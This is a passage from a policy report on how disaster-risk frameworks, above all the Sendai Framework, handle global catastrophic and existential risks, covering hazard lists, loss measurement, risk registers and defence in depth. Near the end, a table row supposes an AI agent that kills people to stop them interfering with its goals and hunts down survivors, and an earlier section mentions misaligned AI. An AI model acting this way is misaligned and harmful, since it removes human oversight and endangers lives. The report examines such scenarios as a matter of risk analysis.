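| Has a global reach | Institutions with a limited geographical reach | COVID-19 |
| Sets off severe, fast cascades across sectors | Ineffective coordination | Fukushima nuclear disaster, 2011 |
| Changes economies and societies irreversibly | Rigid systems | Financial crisis, 2007–2008 |
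| Bypasses response and recovery capacity | Overwhelmed capacity | Hurricane Katrina, 2005 |
| Erodes trust and cooperation | Fragile cooperation | Cold War |
| Is uncertain and complex | Poor management of uncertainty | Deepwater Horizon oil spill, 2010 |
| Affects several governments jointly | Unclear division of responsibility | European migrant crisis, 2015–2016 |
| Often originates in technology | Rules that lag behind innovation | Research on H5N1 bird flu, 2011 |
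| Is new or arises from development | Lack of anticipation | Chernobyl nuclear disaster, 1986 |

The bird flu example is probably the closest to a global catastrophe. Two research groups independently created strains of H5N1 that spread more easily between mammals than the natural virus. An accidental release or deliberate misuse could have started a pandemic, and the debate about how to control such research came after the strains were created.

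The ten characteristics are less useful for telling which hazards could become global catastrophes. A volcanic eruption has no technological origin, is not new and does not spread by itself, yet it is on the list. Hurricane Katrina overwhelmed local, state and federal authorities in the United States and killed more than 1,200 people, but it never threatened the rest of the world. Stauffer and colleagues do not test whether the characteristics are more common in hazards that can escalate than in those that cannot. They choose their examples from disasters with limited potential to escalate, which suggests that ordinary disasters expose the same weaknesses.

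If governments failed to coordinate after Fukushima for the same reasons they would fail in a global catastrophe, fixing the problem for one would help with the other. Stauffer and colleagues make a similar argument when they recommend "circuit-breaker" actions, which stop a disaster from spreading, and suggest adding them to existing contingency plans.

In another recommendation, however, they think that central parts of government will probably have to deal with global catastrophic risks, because the task is too large to add to the work of emergency and disaster agencies. If so, the Framework's text may cover these risks even though the agencies that carry it out are the wrong ones to handle them.

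### The midterm study on existential risk

Earlier in 2023, UNDRR's *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, written for the midterm review, had already placed both existential risk and technological hazards within the scope of the Framework. The report focuses on biotechnology and AI as major drivers of change. It argues that the risks of new technologies were often small compared with their benefits, but that this is no longer so, and that faster change makes it harder for risk managers to keep up. New technologies can do harm through unintended effects, accidents or misuse.

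The claim that the Framework covers technological hazards is easy to accept, since paragraph 15 mentions them. The claim that it covers existential risk depends on reading "large-scale" to include existential catastrophes. That reading is reasonable for biotechnology and AI, where most of the feared accidents and misuse would happen in peacetime, but less so for existential risk in general, because war could also be an existential risk and the UN's definition excludes it.

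The study also has less authority than the Framework or the definition, because it was one of many contributions to the review and governments did not have to accept it. It is not independent support for the briefing on escalating hazards, since Maxime Stauffer was the lead author of both.

### AI and the 2025 hazard list

Stauffer and colleagues hoped their findings would inform the next edition of the hazard list, then in preparation. UNDRR and the International Science Council published a preliminary version in May 2025 as *Update of the UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles*. More than 300 authors and reviewers merged duplicates, such as four entries for tsunamis, and reduced the list from 302 hazards to 282, which is also the number in UNDRR's *The DRR glossary*.

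None of the 282 entries is about AI. The new ones include space debris, marine heatwaves, tunnel failure and Marburg virus. The editors also reorganised the cyber hazards, removing the separate entry for the internet of things and adding entries for advanced persistent threats (long-running, hidden intrusions), denial of service, supply chain attacks and social engineering. International armed conflict and nuclear agents still have their own entries, but climate change still does not.

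The original rules for the list probably explain part of this. A hazard had to be able to affect a community, have a measurable place and time, and be something people could take measures against before and afterwards. The compilers left out complex human activities with no single identifiable hazard, as well as underlying drivers of risk such as climate change. AI could easily fall into either category.

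These rules make sense for a list of floods and chemical spills, where each entry needs a clear definition. They are less suitable for global catastrophes, because the requirement that measures be available could exclude dangers that nobody yet knows how to address.

The omission matters because the list affects what governments record and plan for. UNDRR uses the list's hazard names in the Sendai Framework Monitor, and the Maldives used the list to review its hazards for a 2024–2030 national strategy. If an AI system caused a long power cut, a government could record it as a power outage, which is on the list. The data would then include the deaths and losses, but the standard hazard name would not show that AI was the cause.

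The 2025 edition partly describes how one hazard leads to another. Each hazard's profile now has a diagram showing which hazards can trigger it and which it can trigger. UNDRR and the International Science Council distinguish triggering from amplification, in which one hazard makes another more likely or more severe, as drought does with wildfires. The diagrams show only triggers, although amplification matters most for climate change and AI. The profiles mention amplification elsewhere when information is available.

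### The agreement after 2030

The Framework ends in 2030, so its successor could settle some of these questions. UNDRR and the International Science Council recommend using the hazard list to help measure progress on the development goals that follow 2030. They also recommend looking more closely for emerging hazards in future editions, and the new numbering system leaves room to add them. Their recommendations do not address extreme risks as a separate subject.

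Stauffer and colleagues go further, although they give governments and international bodies general advice rather than draft text for a new agreement. They write that risk assessments currently prioritise the most likely and most frequent events. They want governments to focus on the hazards with the greatest potential to escalate, to analyse and plan for them jointly, and to help countries with less capacity to manage risk.

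Two fairly small changes of wording would remove much of the uncertainty about scope. Governments could add a category above "large-scale disaster" for events in which outside help may never arrive. They could also state that the exclusion of armed conflict does not apply to a conflict's effects on countries that are not fighting. Nuclear-armed states might oppose the second change because it would give other governments an official reason to estimate how many of their citizens a foreign nuclear war could starve. Adding AI to the hazard list should be easier, since UNDRR and the International Science Council revise the list without a General Assembly vote.

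## Assessing and measuring risks that have no record of losses

Even if governments agreed that the Framework covers global catastrophes, they might still not know how likely one is, or whether their work is making it less likely. They can estimate the risk of floods and earthquakes from records of past losses, using models to fill the gaps. But most kinds of global catastrophe have left no usable record, and some have never happened.

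### How analysts measure ordinary disaster risk

Records of past losses come from databases such as DesInventar, which can hold figures for a single district or a smaller area, according to Tripathi's *New UN database to help countries tap climate 'loss and damage' fund*. UNDRR has since built on DesInventar to develop a more detailed system, DELTA Resilience. Analysts combine such records with models to draw a loss exceedance curve, which gives the annual chance of a loss of at least a given amount.

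The earlier calculation for Town A covered floods of only one depth. Suppose engineers now consider four sizes of flood, with at most one flood a year:

| Deaths | Yearly chance of at least this many deaths | Yearly chance of this particular flood | Contribution to average deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 6% | 0.12 |
| 20 | 4% | 2% | 0.40 |
| 200 | 2% | 1.8% | 3.60 |
| 2,000 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 4.00 |
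| Total | | | 8.12 |

The first two columns give the loss exceedance curve. The chance of each flood is the percentage in its row minus the percentage in the next row, so the smallest flood has a chance of 10 − 4 = 6 per cent. Multiplying each flood's chance by its deaths and adding the results gives the average annual loss, about 8 deaths. UNDRR's *Methodology* defines this average as the area under the curve. Analysts usually express it in money, but the same calculation can be used for deaths.

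GFDRR's *Impact and risk* describes a slightly different sum, in which analysts multiply each loss by its exceedance probability. Taken literally, that would give 9 deaths for Town A, which is too high because the 10 per cent chance of at least two deaths already includes the chance of the larger floods.

A second common measure is the probable maximum loss, the loss that has a chosen chance of being equalled or exceeded in a year. Town A's 1-in-50-year loss is 200 deaths and its 1-in-500-year loss is 2,000. A government can use the average to set a yearly budget and the probable maximum loss to decide how large a shock to prepare for. Return periods such as 1 in 50 years are easy to misread as a fixed schedule. PreventionWeb's *Deterministic and probabilistic risk* points out that a house has about a 1 in 5 chance of a 1-in-100-year flood within 25 years.

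Risk estimates are rough even for familiar hazards. UNISDR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction 2015* (2015) treats its own figures as orders of magnitude, because they depend heavily on expert judgement where data are missing. PreventionWeb gives the example of a model predicting that a flood will affect 388,123 people when the data can support only a figure in the hundreds of thousands.

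### Rare events and heavy tails

Nearly half of Town A's average yearly deaths come from a flood with a yearly chance of 0.2 per cent. A century of records has an 82 per cent chance of containing no such flood. An analyst who relied on those records would probably estimate about four deaths a year, half the true figure.

Losses are heavy-tailed when very large events are rare but still account for most of the total. Suppose the yearly chance of a disaster that kills at least *x* people is 10 ÷ *x*. The chance is then 1 per cent for 1,000 deaths, 0.1 per cent for 10,000 and 0.01 per cent for 100,000. Disasters that kill between 1,000 and 10,000 people would add about 23 deaths to the yearly average, and so would disasters in every tenfold range above that. There are nearly seven such ranges between 1,000 deaths and the whole of humanity, but a century of records would probably include events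 from only the first.

PreventionWeb describes average annual loss as having "low sensitivity to uncertainty", which is reasonable for hazards with frequent, moderate losses but not for heavy-tailed ones. If the chance of Town A's largest flood were 0.4 per cent instead of 0.2, a difference too small to detect from a century of records, the average would rise from 8 deaths a year to almost 12.

The World Meteorological Organization's *Quantifying Risk Before Disasters Occur* recommends including possible events that are missing from the historical record. In *Hybrid Loss Exceedance Curve (HLEC) for Disaster Risk Assessment*, Velásquez, Cardona and colleagues propose using local databases for the small-loss end of a loss exceedance curve and models for the catastrophic end.

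Estimates of average losses can be much higher when they include rare events missing from loss records. A test version of UNEP/GRID's *Disaster Risk Platform* puts the modelled average annual loss for buildings and infrastructure worldwide at more than $750 billion, while governments have recorded a little over $100 billion a year in the Sendai Framework Monitor. Incomplete reporting probably explains much of the gap, but some of it may come from rare disasters that did not happen in the past decade.

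UNDRR has become more cautious about average annual loss and probable maximum loss. Its 2019 global assessment, which covered more of the hazards in the Sendai Framework, stopped focusing on them. In *Chapter 3* of that assessment, UNDRR acknowledges that "some readers will be disappointed" and that it may never again publish such figures for individual countries.

### Which inputs are missing

A risk model uses estimates of a hazard's frequency and intensity, exposure, and vulnerability. Analysts usually express vulnerability as a formula that links intensity to damage. They can then compare the model's results with recorded losses.

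| Input | River flood | Volcanic supereruption | Nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Decades of gauge readings | An incomplete geological record | No war between nuclear-armed states using these weapons |
| Intensity | Measured depths | Inferred from smaller eruptions and climate models | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
| Exposure | People on the flood plain | Nearly everyone, through the climate and food supply | Nearly everyone, if smoke causes a nuclear winter |
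| Vulnerability | Damage in past floods | No modern society has been through one | No society has been through a large one |
| Check against losses | Possible | Not possible | Not possible |

Information on vulnerability may be harder to obtain than information on frequency. Engineers know roughly how a metre of water affects a mud-brick house, but nobody has observed how governments, markets and ports respond when harvests fail on several continents at once. The death toll could be several times higher if countries ban grain exports than if they share grain.

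### Substitutes for a record of losses

Geological and astronomical records work best for natural hazards whose frequency people do not affect. Asteroids are the strongest case because astronomers can study old craters, observe asteroids directly and calculate their orbits.

Volcanic risk is harder to assess. Geologists have identified 47 supereruptions, which are eruptions at least 100 times the size of Mount Pinatubo's in 1991. Most date from the past 50 million years, an average of about one every million years. The RAND assessment of 2024, discussed below, gives a return period of roughly 15,000 years, which would make supereruptions about 70 times as frequent as the simple count implies. The assessment presumably allows for erosion and burial, which have destroyed or hidden much of the evidence. Its figure is probably closer to the truth, but it depends heavily on how analysts correct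 for the missing eruptions.

The geological record contains little information about vulnerability. The last known supereruption was at Taupō in New Zealand 26,000 years ago, when nobody depended on farming or imported food. People could also never find a human extinction in their own history, so humanity's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

Scientists can use physical models to calculate how much sunlight a given quantity of smoke or volcanic aerosol would block, and can test the models on smaller events such as the Pinatubo eruption. The estimates are less certain for crops than for the atmosphere, and less certain still for deaths. An estimate of famine deaths after a nuclear war, for example, depends on non-physical assumptions about trade, rationing and livestock. Such models are good evidence that a catastrophe is possible, but they do not give its probability.

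In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported an American missile attack, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Analysts can count such near misses and multiply their frequency by the chance that one leads to war. For example, if a serious false alarm occurred once every ten years and each had a 1 per cent chance of causing a war, the yearly risk would be 0.1 per cent. With a 0.01 per cent chance, the yearly risk would be 0.001 per cent.

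Near misses are evidence of how often safeguards are tested, but the chance that the safeguards will fail when tested is still a guess. Governments also keep many incidents secret. If an officer catches a false alarm, that could be evidence either that the system is dangerous or that its safeguards work.

In a structured expert elicitation, researchers ask specialists for probabilities, have them explain their reasoning and combine the answers. This can work well for experts who regularly find out whether they were right, such as weather forecasters, but nobody has had that feedback on estimates of human extinction. The 2023 survey by Stauffer and colleagues avoided the problem by not asking for probabilities. Elicitation is still useful for finding where experts disagree, if researchers publish the full range of answers and not just an average.

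In a scenario, analysts work through the consequences of one event in detail without estimating its probability. PreventionWeb calls this deterministic assessment and compares it to a stress test, such as checking whether a hospital could cope with a major earthquake. A scenario can reveal a weak point, such as a country's dependence on a single port. But it doesn't show how much to spend on fixing the weak point, and officials may dismiss a severe scenario as unrealistic.

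Of these five, records and physical models deserve the most trust, but they are least available for war, engineered pathogens and new technology. For those hazards, analysts rely mainly on near misses, expert judgement and scenarios. Analysts can use these to compare defences and find obvious weaknesses, but not to tell whether a yearly risk is 0.1 or 0.01 per cent.

### The RAND assessment

The United States has made the most formal attempt by a government to assess these risks together. In 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of the risks over the next 30 years. They must also add strategies for catastrophes to federal emergency plans and hold a national exercise to test them.

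The Act defines a global catastrophic risk as the risk of events that could significantly harm civilisation or set it back on a global scale. *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024) notes that existential risk under the Act means only the potential for human extinction. A permanent collapse with survivors, which Stauffer and colleagues count as existential, would therefore be a global catastrophe in American law.

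The Department of Homeland Security commissioned the assessment from a research centre run by RAND, an American policy institute. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, reviewed the unclassified literature on six hazards:

| Hazard | Likelihood | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supervolcanoes | About 1 in 15,000 a year | Clear that supereruptions occur, but with an incomplete record and limited knowledge of global effects |
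| Asteroids and comets | Country-sized damage about every 100,000 years, global damage every 10 million | Craters and observations of near-Earth objects |
| Climate change | Less than 1% for warming above 4°C | Robust for temperatures in the near term, weaker for later decades and tipping points |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century range from negligible to more than 80% | Good for direct effects, weaker for indirect ones |
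| Severe pandemics | No figure | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, little on laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens |
| Artificial intelligence | No figure, "deeply uncertain" | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

Willis and colleagues based their choice of hazards largely on the Act, although Sundaram and Mani find the criteria behind the Act's list unclear. The Act refers to emerging technologies in general, but the only ones Willis and colleagues cover are AI, as a separate hazard, and synthetic biology, under pandemics.

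The assessment concludes that global catastrophic risk as a whole has been rising and will probably keep rising over the next decade. The increase comes from human activity, since the risk from volcanoes and asteroids should stay the same or fall. For each hazard, the assessment considers deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and loss of human capabilities such as bodily health and control over one's surroundings. An event that killed relatively few people but ended orderly government everywhere would therefore still count as a catastrophe.

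Although the Act calls for estimates of likelihood where they are reasonably feasible, Willis and colleagues choose not to make probabilities their main result, because they would have little confidence in any estimate for some hazards, including one from structured elicitation, when the evidence is so thin. They also argue that the six hazards arise in such different ways that ranking them by a single number would obscure more than it explained. Instead, they describe how each catastrophe could unfold, so that planners can see where to intervene and test their plans against these scenarios.

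They also separate uncertainty that research can reduce from uncertainty that it cannot. The distinction is useful, but they call the first kind aleatory and the second epistemic, which is the reverse of normal usage.

The first reason is fairly convincing for AI and engineered pathogens. A figure of 3 per cent would look more solid than the evidence behind it, and officials might quote it for years. The second reason is weaker, because even rough numbers can help set priorities. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 0.1 per cent, a low figure within the published range, it would still be about 15 times the chance of a supereruption. An 80 per cent chance of nuclear war over a century is about 1.6 per cent a year, or 240 times the chance of a supereruption. A government that refuses to compare probabilities must still divide its budget, and its choices will imply a comparison that nobody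 has examined.

Willis and colleagues advise governments to develop plans and strategies when assessments have adequate evidence behind them. But they find the evidence weakest for AI and deliberate pandemics, where human activity is increasing the risk, so governments that waited for better evidence would be slowest to plan for these. The assessment also recommends that planners adapt to uncertainties that research cannot resolve, which partly addresses this problem.

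### How the UK risk register treats extreme events

Many governments also assess risks to their own country. The UK government keeps a classified assessment and publishes a shorter version, most recently the *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). Officials score each risk's likelihood and impact from 1 to 5, then plot the risk on a grid.

Three features of this method make it hard to give extreme events their full weight. The first is that officials assess a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) describes as the worst plausible version of a risk "after excluding highly unlikely extremes". This keeps local plans affordable, but the excluded extremes may account for most of the expected deaths from a heavy-tailed risk.

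The cut-off for likelihood also affects which risks are assessed. An older method paper for the classified assessment, available through the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), generally required evidence that a risk had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of occurring in the next year, with a separate test for deliberate attacks. A supereruption would meet the 1 in 100,000 threshold, but an impact by an asteroid large enough to cause global damage, at about 1 in 10 million a year, would not.

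The last difficulty is that impact scores have a ceiling. In the UK government's *National Risk Register* (2025), the top band for deaths starts at just over 1,000. A catastrophe that killed 10 per cent of the British population, nearly 7 million people, would receive the same score for deaths as an accident that killed 1,100. The bands are probably the same in the 2026 edition, where "moderate" still means up to 200 deaths, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

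In the register, for example, the government rated "nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK or its allies" as significant in 2025 and 2026, one band below catastrophic. Officials mainly score effects within the UK, so they were presumably considering a limited exchange abroad, not a nuclear winter that would stop food imports.

The government covers slower dangers, including climate change and the effects of AI, in a separate analysis of chronic risks. It argues that the usual scoring of probability and impact works less well for these risks. That is sensible, but some AI risks could also arrive suddenly, and officials might then find that neither document covers them in a form suitable for emergency planning.

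Even a good risk rating does not guarantee good preparation. The UK government had long listed a pandemic among the country's most serious risks, but in the foreword to the 2025 risk register, the responsible minister acknowledged that COVID-19 and the Grenfell Tower fire showed the UK "was not as prepared as it should have been". Part of the problem was that, before 2023, officials had planned for a pandemic of an illness like influenza.

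### Why a mortality target would nearly always record success

Suppose governments applied target A, on disaster deaths, to a global catastrophe that has a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year and would kill 10 per cent of the world's 8.2 billion people. The 0.1 per cent is illustrative, since nobody knows the real figure.

Average deaths a year = 0.001 × 0.10 × 8,200,000,000 = 820,000

UNDRR reports an average of 37,900 recorded disaster deaths a year for 2016–2025, excluding COVID-19. The expected annual toll of this one catastrophe is about 22 times as large. But with a 0.1 per cent chance of happening each year, it has a 99 per cent chance of not happening in ten years.

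| Yearly chance of the catastrophe | Average deaths a year | Chance of a decade without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 1,640,000 | 98.0% |
| 0.1% | 820,000 | 99.0% |
| 0.05% | 410,000 | 99.5% |

Governments would save an average of 410,000 lives a year by halving the risk, and cause an average of 820,000 more deaths a year by doubling it. In either case, the most likely result after ten years is no deaths, so the official statistics would probably not show the change.

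Waiting longer does not help much. Someone who thought the yearly chance of a catastrophe was equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.05 per cent would, after a quiet decade, give the lower figure a probability of 50.1 per cent. Separating the two with any confidence would take several thousand years of data. In the unlikely event of a catastrophe, the target would be missed, but by then that information would be of little use. UNDRR might also exclude the deaths from its main figure, as it did with COVID-19.

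The expected death toll exceeds recorded disaster deaths at any yearly probability above about 1 in 22,000. At lower probabilities, the risk matters less compared with ordinary disasters, but a mortality target is even worse at measuring it.

Willis and colleagues discuss the argument that governments should put harms people are already suffering ahead of unlikely events whose importance comes from trillions of possible future lives. The 820,000 deaths estimated here are all among people alive at the time, so the figure does not depend on how much weight future generations deserve. A government may still reject averages as a basis for policy and give preventing a certain 37,900 deaths priority over preventing an uncertain catastrophe, but it should make that choice openly and not because its main indicator omits the risk.

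### What governments could measure instead

Output targets are the easiest replacement, because the Framework already has them. Governments could count the countries that have a plan for a year of failed harvests, or a laboratory that can identify an unknown pathogen. But a country can meet such a target without being well prepared, just as many limited warning systems count towards target G. A plan for a catastrophe would be even easier to neglect, because decades could pass before anyone needed it.

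Specific outputs, such as months of grain in store or the number of vaccine doses that factories could make in 100 days, are harder to fake and more informative than the existence of a strategy. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* partly follows this approach by combining ratings of each hazard with an assessment of the capabilities needed to prevent or reduce its effects. But capabilities are only useful if they fit the catastrophe, and a stockpile of influenza vaccine would do little against a different virus.

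Stress tests can assess a risk that has no record of losses because they start by assuming the event happens. For example, a country might consume 12 million tonnes of grain a year, grow 8 million, import 4 million and have 3 million in store. If its harvest halved and imports stopped, it would have 7 million tonnes, enough for seven months at the normal rate. Governments could repeat the test every few years and aim to reach twelve months. The test measures something close to vulnerability and doesn't require an estimate of how likely the disaster is.

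However, the result depends on the assumptions. If officials assume that the harvest falls by only a quarter and half the imports still arrive, the same country has 11 million tonnes, enough for eleven months. That is four months more, although the country has not stored any more food. An outside body would therefore need to set the scenario and keep it the same from one test to the next.

In an exercise, officials act out their plans, which can expose problems that a calculation would miss, such as two ministries relying on the same trucks. The American law requires an exercise for this reason. But organisers can choose a mild scenario, and a government can hold the exercise, write down the lessons and never pay for the changes. A better indicator would be the share of problems found in one exercise that the government had fixed by the next.

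Estimated risk is the measure closest to the Framework's aim of reducing risk as well as losses. It works fairly well for asteroids, because astronomers can estimate how many large ones remain undiscovered as they find more and calculate their orbits. An international target could require them to find a certain share. For nuclear war, published estimates range so widely that a treaty that halved the risk would not visibly change them. A government could also lower its estimate by choosing more optimistic experts.

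None of these measures can replace the others, but stress tests and repeated exercises are probably the best starting point for the hazards with the weakest evidence. They do not require agreement on how likely a hazard is, and they can reveal weaknesses before a disaster happens. Governments would have to publish the scenarios, assumptions and results so that outsiders could repeat the calculations. Some governments will probably withhold them as sensitive, which the Framework allows.

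## Reducing vulnerability compared with controlling the hazard

The Sendai Framework aims to lower exposure and vulnerability, and it mostly takes the hazard as given. That makes sense for earthquakes, which no government can prevent, and for some floods. But people create engineered viruses and nuclear wars, and could choose not to. Some other catastrophes might be so severe that no preparation would make much difference.

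Researchers who study global catastrophes used to concentrate on hazards. According to Sundaram and Mani, the field began with scientists who traced simple chains of events, for example from nuclear war to smoke to famine. Later researchers paid more attention to the complex systems that such events would disrupt, which brought their work closer to disaster policy.

### The case for reducing vulnerability

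*Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas 2024, first published in 2018) defines existential risk as hazard × vulnerability × exposure. In the paper's words, "a hazard is what kills us, and a vulnerability is how we die". It uses "exposure" more broadly than the UN does, to mean the point where hazard and vulnerability meet.

Since the factors multiply, even a modest hazard could end a civilisation that was vulnerable enough. Liu and colleagues call such slow or indirect collapses "boring apocalypses". They worry that governments could prevent a nuclear war, believe the danger was over, and lose everything to social strife or ecosystem collapse decades later. They sort vulnerabilities by how they arise:

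- **Ontological:** people cannot live without food, water and air.
- **Passive:** nobody has built a defence, for example against asteroids.
- **Active:** people have built something badly, such as a centralised power grid that a solar flare could disable.
- **Intentional:** a government keeps the weakness on purpose, as when it has nuclear missiles ready to launch on a warning from fallible sensors.

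No law can remove the need for food, but governments can redesign a grid or change how they operate their missiles.

The formula's categories are loosely defined. Liu and colleagues count the lack of an asteroid defence as a vulnerability, although such a defence would control the hazard by deflecting the asteroid. They also list misaligned AI (AI with goals that conflict with human interests) as an intentional vulnerability, and AI in general as a form of exposure. With definitions this broad, almost any useful measure reduces vulnerability or exposure, so the formula gives little help in choosing between measures.

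*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) offers a more practical argument. It divides each scenario into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. In an asteroid strike, for example, nobody deflects the asteroid, dust spreads through the atmosphere and blocks sunlight, and the food system fails. A supereruption or a nuclear war could also block sunlight. New ways of producing food would therefore help after all three, whereas a treaty on warheads would address only nuclear war.

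A defence that works against several hazards is especially useful when nobody knows which hazard will come first. But Avin and colleagues caution that such a defence is not automatically a priority, because its cost, its effectiveness and the likelihood of the hazards also matter.

Vulnerability can also make smaller hazards more dangerous. Researchers usually look for global catastrophes at 7 and 8 on the volcanic explosivity index, which runs from 0 to 8. Mani, Tzachor and Cole question this focus in *Global catastrophic risk from lower magnitude volcanic eruptions* (2021). They identify seven "pinch points" where critical infrastructure, such as shipping lanes and submarine cables, clusters near volcanoes that could produce eruptions of magnitude 3 to 6. Their 2022 paper, *Lower magnitude volcanic eruptions as Global Catastrophic Risk*, lists the Strait of Malacca and the Mediterranean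 among them. Their example of a cascade is the 2010 eruption of Eyjafjallajökull in Iceland, which was only a magnitude 4 but closed European airspace and disrupted supply chains worldwide.

The Eyjafjallajökull eruption is good evidence that an eruption's location matters as well as its size. But it was far from a global catastrophe, and even a larger eruption at a pinch point seems unlikely to kill hundreds of millions of people by itself. Ships can take a longer route around the Strait of Malacca, and crews can repair cables. A moderate eruption would be much more dangerous if it happened when the world was already short of food.

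Researchers call it amplification when a disaster grows far beyond its direct damage. When food prices jump, for example, some governments restrict exports, which usually pushes prices up further. Latent risk is a danger that stays dormant until something else goes wrong. For example, governments might one day cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, and they would have to keep replacing the particles. If a war or pandemic stopped the spraying, temperatures would rise quickly while countries were already in crisis. Avin et al. and Liu et al. both include this scenario.

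### Hazards that allow no second chance

One objection is that nearly everyone is exposed to a global catastrophe. A town can move people off its flood plain, but humanity has nowhere else to go. Exposure still varies somewhat between regions. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites climate models in which a nuclear winter affects Southern Hemisphere islands such as New Zealand less than the northern continents. This difference improves the chance that some people would survive, but it does not help the billions who live elsewhere.

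Preparation may also be useless against the most extreme hazards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that vulnerability and exposure hardly matter for a few of them, such as a physics experiment that made this region of space uninhabitable. If a hazard would kill everyone however well they prepared, the only way to reduce the risk is to make the hazard less likely.

Bangladesh improved its cyclone defences over several decades, after storms that killed hundreds of thousands of people. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this reactive approach "unworkable" for existential risks, because nobody could learn from the first disaster. He adds in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) that people would have to get their precautions "sufficiently right the first time", which few institutions can do. Avin and colleagues likewise consider "build back better"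 inadequate when there is little time to react and no second chance.

This is a good argument against waiting, but not against reducing vulnerability, since a country that stores grain before an eruption is also acting in advance. Bostrom himself thinks resilience and reserves can already reduce some of the smaller existential risks, though he gives priority to preparing for larger ones later this century. The argument also doesn't apply to a catastrophe that kills 10 per cent of humanity, because the survivors could learn from it.

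Bostrom expects most existential risk to come from human activity, especially new technology. People have survived volcanoes and asteroids for hundreds of thousands of years, but they have no such record with engineered pathogens or advanced AI. Sundaram and Mani cite a 2025 study by ÓhÉigeartaigh that similarly rates the existential potential of volcanoes, asteroids and space weather as low, and finds more uncertainty about hazards linked to human activity. The natural hazards, for which governments have to rely most on reducing vulnerability, therefore seem the least likely to cause extinction, though they could still kill a great many people.

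The number of survivors also matters for future generations. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the second war would also prevent all future generations. Most people think the opposite. Today the surviving 1 per cent would be about 82 million people, roughly the population of Germany.

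It is unclear whether survivors could rebuild an industrial society, because earlier generations have already used up much of the coal and oil that was easy to reach. Survivors would also be more vulnerable to the next hazard. *Extinction of the human species* finds that many catastrophes are unlikely to wipe out humanity on their own but could do so in combination. For example, a world recovering from nuclear war might lack the resources to divert an asteroid.

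### Three layers of defence

Reducing vulnerability and controlling the hazard can both be part of the same plan. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (2020), describe three layers of protection:

- **Prevention** makes it less likely that a catastrophe starts.
- **Response** makes it less likely that the catastrophe becomes global. This includes work done in advance to limit the damage.
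- **Resilience** makes it less likely that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. The UN uses the word more broadly.

Controlling the hazard belongs mostly to prevention. Reducing vulnerability belongs mostly to response and resilience.

A risk has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues multiply three probabilities:

Chance of extinction = *c* × *g* × *e*

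Here *c* is the chance that the catastrophe starts, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Suppose *c* is 10 per cent over a century, *g* is 20 per cent and *e* is 5 per cent:

| Change | Chance of a global catastrophe (*c* × *g*) | Chance of extinction (*c* × *g* × *e*) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.1% |
| Halve *c* (prevention) | 1% | 0.05% |
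| Halve *g* (response) | 1% | 0.05% |
| Halve *e* (resilience) | 2% | 0.05% |

Halving any one of three probabilities halves the chance of extinction: that a catastrophe starts, that it then becomes global, and that it then kills everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend working on whichever is easiest to halve. A probability close to 100 per cent is often a poor choice. For example, a large asteroid that hits the Earth will almost certainly cause global damage, so money is better spent on deflecting asteroids and securing food. The first improvements to prevention, response or resilience also tend to be the cheapest, so a large enough budget should cover all three.

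This advice applies only to extinction. As the table shows, halving *e* does nothing to prevent the global catastrophe itself, in which hundreds of millions of people could die. A government that cares mainly about people alive today should therefore put more into prevention and response than the extinction formula implies.

The layers can also interfere with each other. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of travel restrictions that slow a pandemic but delay research on a treatment.

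They classify each risk by how it gets through the layers. Three of their examples are close to the cases below:

| Example | How it starts | How it becomes global | How it could cause extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike and impact winter | Naturally | The damage is global almost at once | People can no longer grow food |
| Terrorists release an engineered virus | Deliberately | Infection spreads step by step | People carry the virus wherever others live |
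| An AI agent kills people to stop them interfering with its goals | Unexpectedly | One sudden advance gives it great power | It deliberately seeks out survivors |

### A magnitude 7 eruption

People can do almost nothing to prevent large volcanic eruptions. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* mentions that some scientists are exploring ways to prevent supereruptions, but for now it recommends monitoring, food reserves and alternative foods. It also states that a magnitude 7 eruption would probably have catastrophic effects worldwide through the climate and the food supply.

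"Probably" seems too strong, because the magnitude 7 eruption of Tambora in 1815, in what is now Indonesia, killed far less than a tenth of humanity. According to *No Place to Hide?*, the ash fell over a large part of South-East Asia. By common estimates the eruption killed tens of thousands of people in the region, and the cold summer of 1816 ruined harvests in Europe and North America. A similar eruption could do more harm today because many more people depend on imported food, or less because transport is faster and farming more productive.

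A simple calculation shows how much would depend on decisions about food. Suppose the world normally harvests 100 units of grain a year and has another 25 in store. People eat 50 units of the harvest, livestock eat 35, and 15 go to other uses.

| Fall in the harvest | Grain left each year | If people get all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70 units | Enough, with 20 units to spare |
| 60% | 40 units | 10 units short, which the stores cover for two and a half years |

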